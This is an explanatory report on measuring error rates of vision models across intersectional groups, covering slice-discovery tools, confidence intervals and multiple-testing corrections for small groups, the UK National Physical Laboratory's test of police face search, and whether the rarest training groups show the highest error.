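With a threshold of 0.4, Slice Finder would report darker-skinned people and never test darker-skinned women. With a threshold of 0.55, it would report darker-skinned women but neither of the broad groups. An auditor interested in intersections should use the program's threshold slider to try several settings.

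A search through many slices also produces false alarms. With eight independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%. Slice Finder limits false alarms with a budget of allowable error. Each test uses some of the budget, and each significant result restores part of it.

In *Looking for Trouble*, Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis object to stopping at the first bad slice, because a group's error rate does not determine the rates of its subgroups. Their program, DivExplorer, measures every combination of attributes above a minimum group size. It can skip all subgroups of a group that is too small, because adding an attribute never makes a group larger. For example, if a test set has 80 darker-skinned women and the minimum is 100, the program can skip darker-skinned women in dim light. *AutoSlicer* (2022) skips any group inside a slice that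 is already significant or too small.

Pastor and colleagues tried DivExplorer on COMPAS, the criminal risk scores also used in the FairVis demonstration. The false positive rate was 8.8% overall, 15.0% for African-American men, 26.7% for African-American men with more than three prior offences, and 30.8% for men in that last group aged 25 to 45. A search limited to race and sex would have found only the 15.0% rate, about half the highest. The overall rate was about 29% in the FairVis example, probably because the two teams counted different scores as risky.

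DivExplorer also divides a group's excess error among its attributes using Shapley values, which average how much each attribute adds across every possible order of adding them. In the Microsoft example, the error rate exceeds the overall rate by 6.5 percentage points for darker-skinned people, 4.5 for women and 14.5 for darker-skinned women. Darker skin adds 6.5 points if it is added first and 10 if it is added after gender, so its share is the average, 8.25 points, and gender's share is the remaining 6.25. For the COMPAS group with the 30.8% rate, prior offences contributed most, followed by race, and sex contributed little.

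The minimum size can exclude the groups an auditor is worried about. Pastor and colleagues set the minimum at 5% of the data in one example. In a test set with the same proportions as FairFace's training split, that would exclude all 126 combinations of race, age and gender, since the largest combination is 3.4% of the data.

### Grouping a model's failures without labels

Most image collections have no such labels. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that needs only the images, their correct answers and the model's predictions. The program first uses CLIP to turn each image into a vector.

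Domino then sorts the images into slices. It assumes that each slice has a typical vector with some spread around it, a typical mix of correct answers and a typical mix of predictions. For an image with vector z, correct answer y and prediction ŷ, the fit with slice j is

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ.

The program assigns each image to the slices in proportion to these values, recalculates the slices from their images, and repeats. If γ is 0, the program groups images by their vectors alone, as in ordinary clustering. A higher γ makes it group together images with the same kind of error, such as missed smiles.

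To describe a slice, Domino takes the average vector of its images and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then scores each of thousands of phrases by multiplying the phrase's vector by the remainder, number by number, and adding up the products. The highest-scoring phrase becomes the description. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, the slice's average is (0.6, 0.7), and its most common class is smiling faces, which average (0.6, 0.2) across the whole class. The remainder is (0, 0.5). The phrase "a smiling person", at (0.9, 0.1), scores 0.05, and "a dark room", at (0.1, 0.9), scores 0.45. Without the subtraction, "a smiling person" would score 0.61, almost as much as the 0.69 for "a dark room".

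Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known slices, made from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some cases the slice was rare in the training data, in some it had many wrong labels, and in others a feature was correlated with the correct answer, so the model could rely on that feature instead. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The correlation cases most resemble association bias, and in those made from photographs, a program that simply sorted images by correct answer and prediction did better than Domino's sorting method.

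*Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) presents a simpler method, Bias-to-Text, which captions the images that a model got wrong and picks out words that are common in those captions. It detected a known gender bias in CelebA and found that an ImageNet model linked bees with flowers. The method can find only what the captions mention, so it would miss a problem with darker-skinned people if the captioning model never described skin tone.

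Automatic descriptions of people can be hard to use. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports Domino's five main slices for a classifier that had to recognise people in CelebA photographs and had an overall error rate of about 5.6%.

| Images in slice | Error rate | One of Domino's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 11,726 | 61.8% | "a band photo of a person" |
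| 2,317 | 24.9% | "a fashion photo of a person" |
| 3,344 | 5.0% | "- bolivia photo of a person" |
| 2,565 | 10.5% | "a photo of judy garland person" |
| 2,307 | 17.6% | "a photo of a tennis person" |

The first slice is a large and serious failure, but the "bolivia" slice has a slightly lower error rate than the dataset as a whole. None of the descriptions includes age, gender or skin tone, so an auditor would have to look through the photographs to find out whether any of these mattered.

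### Letting a language model choose the attributes

Several newer tools label the images first and search for errors afterwards. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to compare pairs of images and suggest attributes of the main object, the background and the picture as a whole. GPT then tags every image for each attribute. The program searches combinations of tags from the top down and drops any combination shared by fewer than ten images. With four attributes, this was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination.

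HiBug2 counts a slice as a failure if the model scores at least 20 percentage points lower on it than it does overall. By this standard, it found 1,086 failing slices for a small network that classified five kinds of bear, and 11,357 for a model that locates people's limbs. Many of these slices overlap, and some are probably due to chance. If a model is right 78% of the time, about 5% of ten-image slices would fall that far below its average by chance.

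A better test is whether the slices help to repair a model. Chen and colleagues added training images chosen from the worst slices and compared the results with adding the same number at random. These are averages of five runs:

| Task and measure | Before | Random images added | Images from HiBug2's slices added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears, accuracy | 78.0% | 81.7% | 83.9% |
| Locating limbs, average precision | 82.2% | 82.9% | 83.9% |
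| Detecting cars and pedestrians, average precision | 65.1% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

The slices were useful for choosing data in all three tasks, but repairing a single slice had side effects. After further training on 20 pictures of white, sitting teddy bears, the classifier's accuracy on such pictures rose from 50.0% to 87.5%, but its accuracy on unrelated failing slices fell from 82.9% to 79.1%.

Chen and colleagues also asked whether different models fail on the same slices. On average, the worst slices overlapped by 86% among four object detectors but by 31% among three bear classifiers. They conclude that the detectors' errors come mostly from difficult images, while the classifiers' errors come more from their training data. But three of the four detectors were trained on COCO, so shared training data could also explain part of the overlap.

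### Whether the slices are real

In a user study by Johnson and colleagues, Domino did better than the other grouping program tested, with 73% of descriptions correct. A description that fitted most of the photographs in a group was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer.

The likely reason is that these programs look for errors and so show an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a smile detector misses 10% of all smiles, including those of 100 out of 1,000 smiling people in hats. It does no worse on people in hats than on anyone else. A program could still collect 20 of those 100 missed faces into a slice, and people looking at it would conclude that hats were the problem. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also show counter-evidence, which here would be smiling people in hats whose smiles the detector found.

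Later benchmarks mostly test whether a program can find slices that researchers already know about. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compared four methods on 886 public test cases from the Domino project. Its own method usually came first and Domino second. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises benchmarks for relying on artificial correlations, and offers a benchmark in which experts marked real failures of object detectors and a segmentation model. Its method uses a language model to propose failures and a vision-language model to look for them in particular parts of the images.

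These benchmarks measure whether a program finds a failure, but not whether a person understands it correctly. Chen and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate such tools, partly because people describe the same group of images differently.

### Biases in the search itself

Tools that start from unlabelled images use another model to compare the images or identify what they show. If that model does not distinguish two groups, the tool will probably miss a difference between them. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of 900 people in one group and 30% of 100 people in another, and CLIP, used to compare the images, gives both groups similar vectors. Clustering by appearance would mix the groups, with a combined error rate of 7.5%. Giving more weight to errors would gather the 75 mistakes into one slice, but 45 of them would come from the group with the lower error rate. Comparing error rates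 by group label would show the sixfold difference.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that vectors learned from web images and captions may bring social biases into the slices and their descriptions. They also ask whether such tools are less likely to flag under-represented groups. They report success by type of slice and not by who appears in it, so their tests leave this question open.

The choice of attributes can have the same effect. HiBug2's attributes for people include the colour of their clothes and whether they are standing on one leg, but not gender, age or skin tone, so it could not report a high error rate for darker-skinned women as a group. Its predecessor, HiBug, included skin tone, but its tags mixed colours with ethnicity and included "light and dark", "gray" and "Asian".

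Chen and colleagues argue that a few wrong tags will rarely change a slice's average. That is reasonable for random mistakes in a large slice, but not for mistakes concentrated in one group. For example, if GPT tagged neutral faces as frowning more often for men than for women, those mistakes would distort any comparison of how well a model recognises frowns in men and women.

Tools can also search the audited model's own internal numbers instead of CLIP's vectors. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, this made the slices nearly 15 percentage points less accurate on average, but the difference was much smaller in the correlation cases. A model that relies on a feature has to represent it somehow. *CB-SLICE* (2026) applies this idea to models that first predict a set of named concepts and then use them to choose an answer. Its slices are tied to concepts that affect the model's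 decisions, but a group that matches none of the concepts would remain unnamed.

Few of the tools that start from images are designed to find intersectional groups of people. *Data-Driven Analysis of Intersectional Bias in Image Classification* (2025) combines image features such as lighting, background and occlusion, not attributes of people. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) notes that most intersectional work measures disparities among groups chosen in advance. Its own method changes one attribute in a text-to-image model and records how the others change. For instance, changing a prompt from "doctor" to "female doctor" may also make the people in the pictures younger. This can reveal interactions between attributes, but it does not measure error rates. To measure error rates, an auditor's best option is still to label people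 in a test set and use a program like DivExplorer with a low minimum group size.

### Before and after training

A tool that analyzes an image collection is most useful while a developer can still change the collection. REVISE can flag that a group is rare, usually in the background, or photographed mostly in one part of the world, and the developer can then look for different pictures. It cannot show whether a model will miss more women because they are smaller in the training images, or whether it will use a kitchen as a cue that someone is a woman, because that requires a trained model's predictions.

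A tool that examines a model can also find failures that people would not think to look for in the data. HiBug2 found that BLIP, a model trained on images and text, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained a man-made object such as a zoo fence.

These tools can measure errors only for the kinds of people and scenes in the test images. Chen and colleagues tried to predict further failures by replacing a tag in a failing slice with a similar one, or by asking GPT which combinations would be difficult. On average, the models did 7.6% to 64.6% worse on the predicted slices than overall, depending on the task and method. The researchers still needed photographs of each new combination to check the predictions.

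## How reliably error can be measured in small groups

An auditor may have too few photographs of a group to measure its error rate reliably. The smallest of FairFace's 126 combinations of race, age and gender has 22 faces. If a model classifies 20 of them correctly, its accuracy on those faces is 91%, but it could easily have classified 18 or all 22 correctly in a different sample of 22 from the same group. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples.

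The simplest formula gives a range of 79% to 103% here, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval behaves better with small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of images and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 20 correct answers out of 22, it runs from 72% to 97%. At the same rate on 2,972 images, the size of FairFace's largest combination, it runs from 90% to 92%. Even a perfect score on 22 images leaves a range of 85% to 100%.

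Measures such as recall make the shortage worse because they use only some of the images. If 11 of the 22 people are smiling and the model detects 10 of the smiles, the interval for recall runs from 62% to 98%. Comparing two groups also takes many images. An auditor needs about 430 images of each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%.

These calculations assume that every image is a separate piece of evidence. Ten photographs of one person are not, because a model that fails on one of them is likely to fail on others. If each person supplies m photographs and the results for the same person have a correlation of ρ, then n photographs are worth about

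n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 22 people, ten photographs each and a correlation of 0.3, the 220 photographs are worth about 59.

### False alarms among many groups

An auditor who tests all 126 FairFace groups at the 5% significance level should expect about six false alarms even if the model treats every group alike.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A group then counts as different only if its p-value is below 0.0004. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.) With this stricter threshold, an audit misses more real disparities. Detecting the difference between error rates of 5% and 10% would take about 1,050 images per group instead of 430.

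The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one below 0.05 × rank / 126, and reports that group and every group with a smaller p-value. The threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value is about 0.004. The method aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the groups reported, which suits an auditor who wants a list of groups to investigate and can tolerate a few mistakes.

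Neither method corrects the error rates, and the highest rate in a long list is usually an overestimate. Suppose a model's true error rate is 9.1% for all 126 groups, and the auditor has 22 images of each. About 15 groups would have no errors, and there is a 77% chance that at least one group would have six or more, a rate of at least 27%. In that case, an auditor who reported the gap between the best and worst groups would report a disparity of at least 27 percentage points where none exists. Testing the worst group again on new images would usually reveal the mistake.

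A minimum group size, like DivExplorer's, reduces this problem but excludes many intersectional groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from hospital records. Its test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes includes 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender, 8 have fewer than ten patients and nearly half have fewer than 25. Auditors sometimes merge such groups into an "other" category, where a high error rate in one group can cancel out a low one in another.

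### Borrowing strength from other groups

A group's error rate is easier to estimate if the auditor also uses what the other groups reveal. One method, empirical Bayes, moves each observed rate towards the average:

estimate = average + w × (observed rate − average), with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here σ² is the variance from the group's limited sample, and τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups. Suppose the average error rate is 9.1% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. For a group with six errors in 22 images, w is 0.19, so the estimate falls from 27% to 12.6%. With the same observed rate on 2,972 images, w is 0.97 and the estimate hardly changes.

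Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression also uses the attributes that groups share. It models the true rate of group a as

μ_a = θ₀ + θ · φ_a,

where φ_a is a list of the group's features and θ holds a weight for each. Some features are single attribute values, such as "Hispanic" or "aged 80 to 99". Others stand for one exact combination, such as Hispanic women aged 80 to 99. The auditor can add averages that might explain a difference harmlessly, such as the number of earlier hospital visits or, for photographs, brightness.

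The method chooses the weights that minimise

Σ (θ₀ + θ · φ_a − Z_a)² / σ_a² + λ Σ |θ_j|,

where Z_a is the observed rate and σ_a² its sampling variance. The first sum penalises estimates that are far from the observed rates, and it counts large groups more because their rates are more precise. The second penalises every weight that is not zero, with λ setting how heavily. With λ at zero, each group keeps its observed rate. With a very large λ, every group gets the same average. Herlihy and colleagues choose a value in between by fitting the model to part of the data and checking its estimates on the rest.

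If a model makes more errors on women and on old people generally, the error estimate for the six Hispanic women over 80 reflects both patterns. Their own results change the estimate further only if they are strong enough to outweigh the penalty for departing from those patterns.

Herlihy and colleagues tested structured regression by treating 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so that they knew the true rates, and repeatedly drawing samples of 5,000. Structured regression was much more accurate than using each group's observed rate, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Empirical Bayes was about as accurate overall and slightly more accurate for large groups. Structured regression improved certainty less than accuracy, narrowing the confidence intervals by at most about 20%, which is roughly the effect of adding 12 people to a group of 22.

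The main danger is that the method can hide a group with an exceptionally high error rate. In the empirical Bayes example, if the small group's true error rate was 27%, the estimate of 12.6% would be less than half the true rate. An auditor should therefore publish the observed rates and group sizes alongside the adjusted estimates. Herlihy and colleagues tested hospital and speech-recognition data, not images, but the method requires only a rate and some attributes for each group.

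Herlihy and colleagues also show how to test whether a combination of attributes affects errors beyond the separate effects of each attribute. The auditor fits one statistical model with race and gender as separate features and another that adds their combinations, then checks whether the second fits significantly better. If it doesn't, the audited model's errors on Black women may just reflect its separate problems with Black people and with women, or the sample may be too small to tell. In the hospital data, the researchers detected no variation between groups in the false negative rate, but the intervals were so wide that they called the result inconclusive, not evidence of equality.

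### When there are too many groups to check

A computer can calculate the error rates for 126 groups almost instantly. But 30 yes-or-no attributes produce about 206 trillion groups if any attribute can be left unspecified. Kearns and colleagues asked whether an auditor could find the worst group without checking every one.

Searching for unfairly treated groups is provably equivalent to a known problem in machine learning called weak agnostic learning, which is the search for a rule that predicts labels better than chance. Suppose a smile detector is tested on people who are not smiling, and everyone it wrongly reports as smiling is marked. If a group has a high false positive rate, the rule that defines the group, such as "female, over 70 and wearing glasses", helps to predict who is marked. Finding such a rule is hard in the worst case even when the rules are this simple, so no fast method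 is likely to succeed on every dataset.

Auditing can still work despite this result. Ordinary learning methods often find good rules in real data, and the equivalence means that an auditor can use them to look for badly served groups. Kearns and colleagues did this with fast regression methods on a dataset about communities and crime, using 18 protected attributes. But if such a search finds nothing, a badly served group may still exist.

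The auditor also has to restrict what counts as a group. The people a model misclassifies have an error rate of 100% as a group, so any imperfect model would fail a test that allowed every possible set of people. Kearns and colleagues allow only groups whose definitions are simple enough.

Their standard of fairness also multiplies a group's gap by its share of the population. A gap of 20 points for 1% of people counts the same as a gap of one point for 20% of them. This weighting keeps tiny groups from producing constant false alarms, but it lets a model pass while performing very badly on a small group.

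### FHIBE and the cost of more photographs

The most direct remedy is to collect more test images, as Sony did with FHIBE, an image set for testing models. AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) describes FHIBE, a project Xiang leads, as the first publicly available and globally diverse set of human images collected with consent. Sony AI argues that the lack of such data had led some developers not to check their models for bias at all.

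Participants could report more than one ancestry, so an auditor has to decide whether to count someone with African and European ancestry in both groups or in a separate one.

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) describes FHIBE as designed to test models across cameras, lighting and distances as well as groups of people. An auditor can therefore include lighting as a feature in a structured regression.

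Sony's dataset is large enough to measure error reliably for some intersections but not all. It has roughly 2,000 participants, with about five images of each. Dividing them evenly into four groups by gender and skin tone would give 500 people per group, while dividing them evenly into 126 groups like FairFace's would give about 16 people and 80 images per group. If a model were right on 91% of those 80 images, and every image counted as independent, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 83% to 95%. If the model were always either right on all of a person's images or wrong on all of them, the interval would run from about 68% to 98%. The real groups are unlikely to be equal in size, so some intervals would be even wider.

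Nature Asia reports that FHIBE includes a notable proportion of people whom other datasets often leave out, which matters more for measuring error in small groups than its total size. Its makers found it expensive to build, and a dataset with 430 people in each of 126 groups would need about 54,000 participants, 27 times as many as FHIBE has.

### The UK test of police face search

British police use face recognition to search for suspects in old photographs and video. An officer submits a picture, called the probe, and the software compares it with custody photographs in the Police National Database and returns the most similar faces. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025), a report for the Home Office, tested the software in use, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product.

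The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, who gave informed consent and stated their own ethnicity and gender:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53 | 45 |
| Black | 60 | 51 |
| White | 82 | 86 |
| Mixed and other | 8 | 16 |

It searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men. The database contained another photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches. In 3,914 searches it did not, so any match would be wrong. The false positive rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one face above the similarity threshold.

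With no threshold, the software ranked the correct person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even if the person is not in the database. The table gives the results, in per cent, at the thresholds the laboratory tested:

| Threshold | Correct person found, all | False positives, White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
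| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 2.4 | 18.6 | 23.7 | 6.2 | 38.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 26.8 | 71.6 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the error rate for Black people is 5.5% overall, but the rate for Black women is about 25 times the rate for Black men. An audit by ethnicity alone would have missed this difference, and an audit by gender alone would have found only a rate of 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men.

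The threshold also changes how large the disparity looks. When it is lowered from 0.80 to 0.70, the ratio between the Black and White false positive rates falls from about 140 to about 4, while the difference between them grows from 5 percentage points to 39. Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives in this test, but the software then found the correct person less often, in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for White people and 86.9% for Black people. Black men, who had very few false positives at 0.80, had the lowest rate, 83.0%.

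### How certain the police results are

The 9.9% rate for Black women comes from 60 people. If everyone supplied a similar number of photographs, these women account for roughly 590 of the searches that should have found nobody. If those searches were independent, the standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) would be 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory's published standard error is 2.6 points, so the searches provide only about as much information as 130 independent ones. The 95% interval is wide, from about 5% to 15%, but still far above the 0.4% rate for Black men.

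The standard error of the false positive rate for White volunteers is 0.04 percentage points, as large as the rate itself, as would be expected if only one of the 168 had any false positives. In that case, a second volunteer with as many false positives would have halved the ratio of 140. The evidence that White people had fewer false positives is strong, but the size of the ratio is too imprecise to rely on.

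The gender gap also seems to depend on ethnicity. Among Asian volunteers, the rate at 0.80 was higher for men (5.3%) than for women (3.0%), though this difference was not significant. Women's rate minus men's was 9.5 points for Black volunteers and −2.3 points for Asian volunteers. These gaps differ by 11.8 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adding separate effects for being Asian, Black and female would not reproduce this pattern.

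The laboratory did not correct for multiple tests and wrote that such methods "were not needed in this evaluation". Its two tables of results contain 12 main comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would require p-values below about 0.004. The differences between ethnic groups and between Black women and Black men would still be significant, but the overall difference between women and men (p = 0.025) would not. The laboratory also chose the 0.80 threshold because differences were visible there, which makes the p-values somewhat less reliable.

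At 0.85, the laboratory considered the differences in false positives too small to be statistically significant. Under its criteria, a system counts as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant, so a smaller test is easier to pass. The laboratory partly recognised this problem when it noted that differences would have been harder to detect with fewer volunteers. At 0.90, none of the 60 Black women had a false positive, but the true rate for such women could still be as high as about 5%.

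The test also differed from police work. The test photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, while police often search with poor images from security cameras. The real database has about 19 million custody photographs, about 100 times as many as the test used, so each search has far more chances to return a wrong face at the same threshold.

A false match puts the person in the custody database at risk, not the unknown person in the probe. The laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.70 if the probes had the same ethnic and gender mix as people arrested by police. White men, who made up 69% of arrests, would be 29% of these candidates, and Black women, who made up 1% of arrests, would be 9%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm, but Black women would still appear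 far more often than their share of searches would suggest.

### The Home Office's reply and the replacement

In its *Summary* (2025) of the test, published on 4 December, the Home Office acknowledged that the algorithm was more likely to include some groups wrongly "in a limited set of circumstances". It reported a correct-match rate of over 99% at the setting police use. The summary does not give that setting, but in the laboratory's test the rate was this high only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the disparities were large.

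The Home Office argued that existing safeguards reduce the risk. Police must treat a match as intelligence, not evidence, and a trained user and an investigating officer must both examine it. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its results do not show how many false matches these checks would catch. The police reissued their guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before and was disappointed not to have been told sooner.

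The police were also using old software. The current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that its upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, so the test results may not apply to its newer products.

The Home Office had already bought a replacement algorithm from another company, Idemia, and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. The laboratory tested it too, with a similar but not identical method and set of photographs. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, it found the correct person in 100% of searches, with no significant variation between groups. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test specifies that this holds at some settings, and the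 Home Office had not yet chosen which settings police would use. Finding everyone without a significant disparity is a clear improvement on Cognitec 5.5, which at 0.90 avoided false positives only by missing 8% of the right people. But if the test again had about 60 Black women, it could not rule out a smaller disparity.

In November 2026, the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarising Guardian coverage. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, and some acted on matches without enough checks. Inspectors also found that officers had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. These findings weaken the Home Office's argument that human review protects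 people from the algorithm's errors.

Police made 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). CaraComp sells face-comparison software and took the figures from the inspectorate. The 74% includes wrong matches, so it doesn't measure accuracy.

A week before the inspection report, the government announced plans for a law on police use of face recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Neither Bot Mutiny nor CaraComp reports whether police have switched to Idemia's algorithm, so it is unclear which software the inspectors' finding about bias applies to.

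## Whether the rarest groups have the highest error

An auditor who has only a training set can count the images in each intersectional group and warn about the smallest groups. Once someone has trained and tested a model, the auditor can check whether those groups have the highest error rates.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose an auditor flags the two smallest of six groups in a smile detector's training set. Tests then show that two groups have error rates above 10%, and these are the groups the auditor should have flagged.

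| Group | Training images | Flagged | Error rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older women | 600 | Yes | 16% | Hit |
| Older men | 900 | Yes | 7% | False alarm |
| Middle-aged women | 5,000 | No | 14% | Miss |
| Middle-aged men | 6,000 | No | 5% | Correctly left alone |
| Young men | 8,000 | No | 6% | Correctly left alone |
| Young women | 9,000 | No | 4% | Correctly left alone |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders as a whole. The auditor ranks the groups from smallest to largest and again from highest error to lowest, and calculates

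ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a group's two ranks and n is the number of groups. The result is 1 if the orders match exactly, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here it is 0.89, which is high, yet half of the auditor's flags were wrong. A correlation can be high because the large groups are in the right order, which is little help to someone who acts only on the smallest.

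With few groups, a high correlation can also arise by chance. Random orders of six groups give a correlation of 0.83 or more about 3% of the time. The ranks also ignore sampling error, so two groups with overlapping confidence intervals could easily swap places in a new test. The papers discussed below do not report these correlations, so those given here are this report's calculations from published figures.

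### Gender classifiers and BalancedFace

*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues, 2025) scores five face datasets on inclusivity and diversity. Inclusivity is the share of expected groups that appear in the dataset, calculated separately for age, gender and race and then averaged. A dataset can therefore get the top inclusivity score without including any Black women over 70, because Black people, women and people over 70 are counted separately. Diversity is the inverse of the imbalance ratio between intersectional groups, so a score of 1 means that the groups are all the same size.

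FairFace includes Southeast Asians and people over 70, although Krug and Stober found few people over 70 in it. Bahiru and colleagues mistakenly write in their audit that even the two best datasets, FairFace and UTKFace, lacked both groups.

Bahiru and colleagues combined FairFace and UTKFace with pictures from other collections to fill the gaps they had found. They aimed for equal shares across 189 combinations of age, race and gender, and called the result BalancedFace. They then trained the same type of network on each dataset. For two of the models, the table gives the percentage of people whose gender the model classified correctly.

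| | FairFace, women | FairFace, men | BalancedFace, women | BalancedFace, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 79.2 | 74.7 | 78.5 | 76.0 |
| Black | 65.0 | 75.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| East Asian | 84.5 | 68.2 | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Indian | 75.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 80.7 | 70.3 | 79.0 | 71.5 |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 19.5 percentage points to 9.5. Bahiru and colleagues see this as evidence that the make-up of the data is decisive. But they seem to have tested each model on held-out images from its own dataset, so part of the drop may come from the difference in test photographs.

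Balancing the groups made their errors less unequal but hardly changed their order. Across the ten groups, the rank correlation between the FairFace and BalancedFace results is 0.88. If small numbers had put Black women and Southeast Asian men near the bottom, equal numbers should have moved them up, but they were the bottom two groups with BalancedFace.

The FairFace errors also look more like a bias towards one answer than the result of a shortage of images. The model did much worse on Black women than on Black men, and much worse on East Asian men than on East Asian women. We would expect this if it answered "male" too often for Black faces and "female" too often for East Asian faces. Age shows a similar pattern. The model correctly classified the gender of 57.9% of women and 88.4% of men in their sixties, but 83.3% of girls and 52.4% of boys aged 3 to 9. The scarcity of people in their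 sixties would not by itself predict that the errors would fall on the women.

The training method also matters. A model that FairFace's makers trained on the same dataset classified 91.7% of Black women correctly, compared with 65.0% for Bahiru and colleagues' model. Bahiru and colleagues used a small network pre-trained on ImageNet and adjusted only its final layers. The two tests used different photographs, but the number of Black women in the training data cannot explain the 27-point gap, because both models were trained on the same dataset.

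### Deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector classifies a picture of a face as real or AI-generated. Its false positives are real photographs labelled as fake. In *AI-Face*, Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) assembled about 400,000 real faces and 1.2 million generated ones, and tested 12 detectors on a fifth of these images. A program measured the main skin colour in each picture and matched it to the ten-shade Monk scale. Lin and colleagues grouped the shades as light (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and dark (7 to 10).

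*Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) reports a training set with about 485,000 images of medium-skinned women and 4,600 of light-skinned men, a ratio of more than 105 to 1.

They do not list the other four sizes, but the order can be worked out from the published error rates. One detector mislabelled 20.74% of real photographs of dark-skinned men, 33.02% of those of dark-skinned women and 25.47% of the two groups combined. The combined rate is an average weighted by the number of photographs in each group, so men must make up (33.02 − 25.47) / (33.02 − 20.74) = 61% of those photographs. The same calculation for the other groups gives the approximate sizes below, if the training and test sets have the same mix of groups. The error rates below are averages over the 12 detectors.

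| Group | Training images | Real photographs labelled fake | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned men | 4,600 | 20.6% | 1.1% |
| Light-skinned women | about 8,000 | 23.2% | 1.0% |
| Dark-skinned women | about 130,000 | 16.8% | 3.1% |
| Dark-skinned men | about 240,000 | 10.9% | 1.5% |
| Medium-skinned men | about 450,000 | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Medium-skinned women | 485,000 | 18.2% | 1.1% |

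The two smallest groups usually had the highest false positive rates. They were the two worst groups for eight of the 12 detectors, and one of them was among the worst two for each of the other four. An auditor who flagged both groups for every detector would have been right 20 times out of 24, compared with about eight by guessing. Rarity predicted the full ranking of groups less well. The rank correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.71, with a median of 0.51, mainly because medium-skinned women had a high error rate despite being the largest group.

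For missed fakes, the same flags would have been worse than guessing, with three hits out of 24. Dark-skinned women had the highest rate of missed fakes with every detector, although the training set had about 28 times as many images of them as of light-skinned men. The rank correlations range from −0.60 to 0.66. The 12 detectors shared a training set and a test set, so their results are not independent.

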